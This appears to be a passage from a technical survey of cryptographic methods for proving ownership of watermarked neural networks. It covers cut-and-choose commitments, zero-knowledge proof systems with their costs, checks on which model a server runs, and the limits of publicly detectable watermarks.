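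The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for a live verifier. The owner hashes the list of commitments and uses the bits of the hash in place of the coin tosses. Anyone can recompute the hash, and the owner publishes the opened half once, as part of the verification key. But a cheat can now retry in private, changing one random string at a time until the hash selects a convenient half. With 16 pairs, this would take about 65,536 attempts, which is easy for a computer. With n = 128, there are 512 pairs, and the cheat's chance per attempt is far below 2⁻¹²⁸, even if the test tolerates a few misses.

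Mark trains the model only on the roughly 2n unopened pairs. In PVerify, the owner gives a zero-knowledge argument (a proof that is sound against efficient cheaters) that they know the contents of the unopened commitments and that the model gives the committed label for all but a fraction ε of them. Except with negligible probability, at most n of these pairs can have correct labels, so about n are genuine triggers. In the worst case, all 2εn permitted misses fall on those n triggers, so the real tolerance is 2ε instead of ε. Starting with more pairs brings the tolerance closer to ε.

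For CIFAR images and n = 128, the published key would be about 0.8 megabytes, nearly all of it opened images. Opening half the set is safe for random images but not for DeepTracer's collages.

Cut-and-choose doesn't catch an accuser who uses adversarial examples, because the labels on those examples really are wrong. The opened half of the accuser's triggers could still help, since it is a random sample that anyone can run on unrelated models.

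### Proofs for real networks

Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of this proof as an open problem. Sheybani and colleagues built a working system for a different watermark, DeepSigns, which stores a message in the average activity of neurons in one layer. The proof covers these steps:

1. Run the secret trigger inputs through the suspect model up to the marked layer.
2. Average the neurons' activity and multiply it by a secret matrix.
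3. Round each result to 0 or 1.
4. Compare these bits with the owner's secret message, and accept if the share of wrong bits is below a public limit.

The model is public, but the trigger inputs, the matrix and the message stay hidden. Sheybani and colleagues also list the position of the marked layer as secret. But a verifier has to know which computation the proof covers, and that computation stops at the marked layer, so the verifier can infer the layer's position.

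The two test networks carried a 32-bit message in the first hidden layer, so the proof did not have to cover a whole network. Verification took 29 milliseconds for the larger network and 1 millisecond for the smaller one. The proof system, Groth16, needs a separate setup for each network, and whoever runs the setup could forge proofs by keeping the random numbers used in it. The owner and the verifier therefore still have to trust that person or organization, which never sees the watermark key.

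A more serious weakness is that the proof shows only that some inputs, matrix and message fit the model, and such a combination exists for every model. A dishonest prover can choose any inputs and matrix, then claim the resulting bits as the message. Sheybani and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the prover follows the protocol, which is hard to justify in a lawsuit, where the prover may have a reason to cheat.

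The remedy is to make a dated commitment to all the secret inputs and have the proof also show that the inputs match the commitment. Bagad, Domb and colleagues, in *Provable Watermark Extraction*, do part of this for Stable Signature, a watermark for generated images. The network that reads the mark has to stay private, so they publish a commitment to its weights along with the watermarking system. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) instead fixes the mark-reading network during the setup of the proof system. Commitments add computation, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) warns that checking them can account for most of the computation in proofs about larger models.

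*PK-PoMLO* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2026) restricts the claimant's choice of 128-bit message by deriving it from the owner's digital signature and recording the signature on a blockchain. The record doesn't cover the secret matrix, so a false claimant could still fit a matrix to somebody else's model. A verifier also has to read the watermark under the owner's supervision, and the paper leaves a zero-knowledge proof of that step to future work.

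Published timings for general systems, which prove that a network computed an output correctly, suggest how long larger ownership proofs would take. Mystique, which the survey lists, is one such system, and *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a more recent one. The table compares them with ZKROWNN and with Bagad and colleagues' zkDL++.

| System | Computation covered by the proof | Proving time | Proof size | Hidden |
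|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKROWNN | First layer of an MNIST network, about 400,000 weights | 45 s | 127 bytes | Triggers, matrix, message |
| ZKROWNN | First layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, about 900 weights | 11 s | 127 bytes | Triggers, matrix, message |
| zkDL++ | Network that reads an image mark, nine convolution layers | 5.4 minutes | Not reported | That network's weights, key |
| Mystique | ResNet-101, 42.5 million weights | 262 s | 0.99 GB | Model's weights |
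| ZKTorch | ResNet-50, about 25 million weights | 6,270 s | 85 KB | Model's weights |

With n = 128, the 2018 protocol has to prove the model's answers to about 256 images. If each took as long as in the last row, the proof would take 19 days. At Mystique's speed, it would take 19 hours but fill about 250 gigabytes. These are rough upper estimates, because proving many images together can be more efficient and the disputed model's weights don't have to be hidden. An owner needs only one proof per suspect model, so even a few days might be acceptable in a lawsuit.

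Zero-knowledge proofs are harder to produce for language models. ZKTorch took 1,398 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-J, which has about six billion weights, so 81 fingerprint prompts would take about 31 hours at that rate. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, but describes the work as computationally intensive. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) suggests that ZKROWNN's components could extend to language models because its proofs are small and quick to verify. That argument is weak because most of the computation goes into producing the proof.

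### Which model is the server running?

PVerify and ZKROWNN prove claims about a particular model file, which the owner and the verifier must both have. If the suspect offers only a web service, somebody has to obtain the file first, probably through a court order. The suspect could then hand over an unmarked model and continue to serve the stolen one. Without the file, the owner would have to send trigger images to the service, and a zero-knowledge proof can't hide those images from the server that has to process them.

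A server could prove which model it runs. *TeleSparse* (2025) describes a service that commits to its weights and attaches to every answer a proof that those weights produced it. A judge who has the disputed file could check that the commitment matches the file and that the answers come from it. But the suspect would have to cooperate and produce a proof for every customer's query. Otherwise, the server could switch to an innocent model only when it recognised the judge.

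Without cooperation, a verifier can compare the server's behaviour with that of the file. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this for language models by repeatedly asking questions that call for a one-token answer, recording how often each answer appears, and measuring the distance between the two sets of frequencies. In tests on 165 models, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it wrongly accepted 7.3% of different models and wrongly rejected the same share of identical ones. With about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. The method is too unreliable to convict anyone, but its results could give a judge grounds to demand a closer inspection.

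A proof doesn't establish who marked the model first either, so the judge still has to compare the dates of the commitments.

### Public detection and robustness

Work on generated images and text shows how difficult it is to make a watermark that anyone can check and that also survives changes. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, found no image watermark that was robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable. They first describe one that lacks only robustness. The owner signs all of the image data except the lowest bit of each colour value, then writes the signature into those bits. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but ordinary compression destroys it.

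The robust version signs an embedding, a short numerical summary that should change little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It provably works if a suitable embedding exists. With current embedding models, however, an attacker can exploit this tolerance for harmless changes by altering an unrelated picture until its embedding matches a signed one.

Making a text watermark survive editing conflicts with the usual definition of forgery for digital signatures, which covers any new message that passes verification. An edited text would pass even though the model never wrote it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) therefore counts a text as forged only if it is far from everything the attacker received from the model. The paper's construction satisfies this definition for substitutions, which replace some symbols and leave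 the others in place.

A provider can also keep its detection key secret while still proving that it used the right one. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which an auditor sends disguised pieces of a text to the provider. The provider processes them with its secret key and returns a proof that it used the key it had committed to. The auditor then calculates the result without revealing the text to the provider. The system detected 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens, with six false alarms in a million unmarked texts. Paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme in the paper's tests.

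Luan and colleagues also showed that somebody without the key can use a detector's outputs to assemble a text that it classifies as marked. Ownership proofs carry a similar risk, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the key but still reveals whether the test succeeded. If an owner agreed to test any submitted model, a thief could alter a stolen copy a little at a time and resubmit it until the test failed. An owner can limit this risk by giving proofs only in actual disputes.
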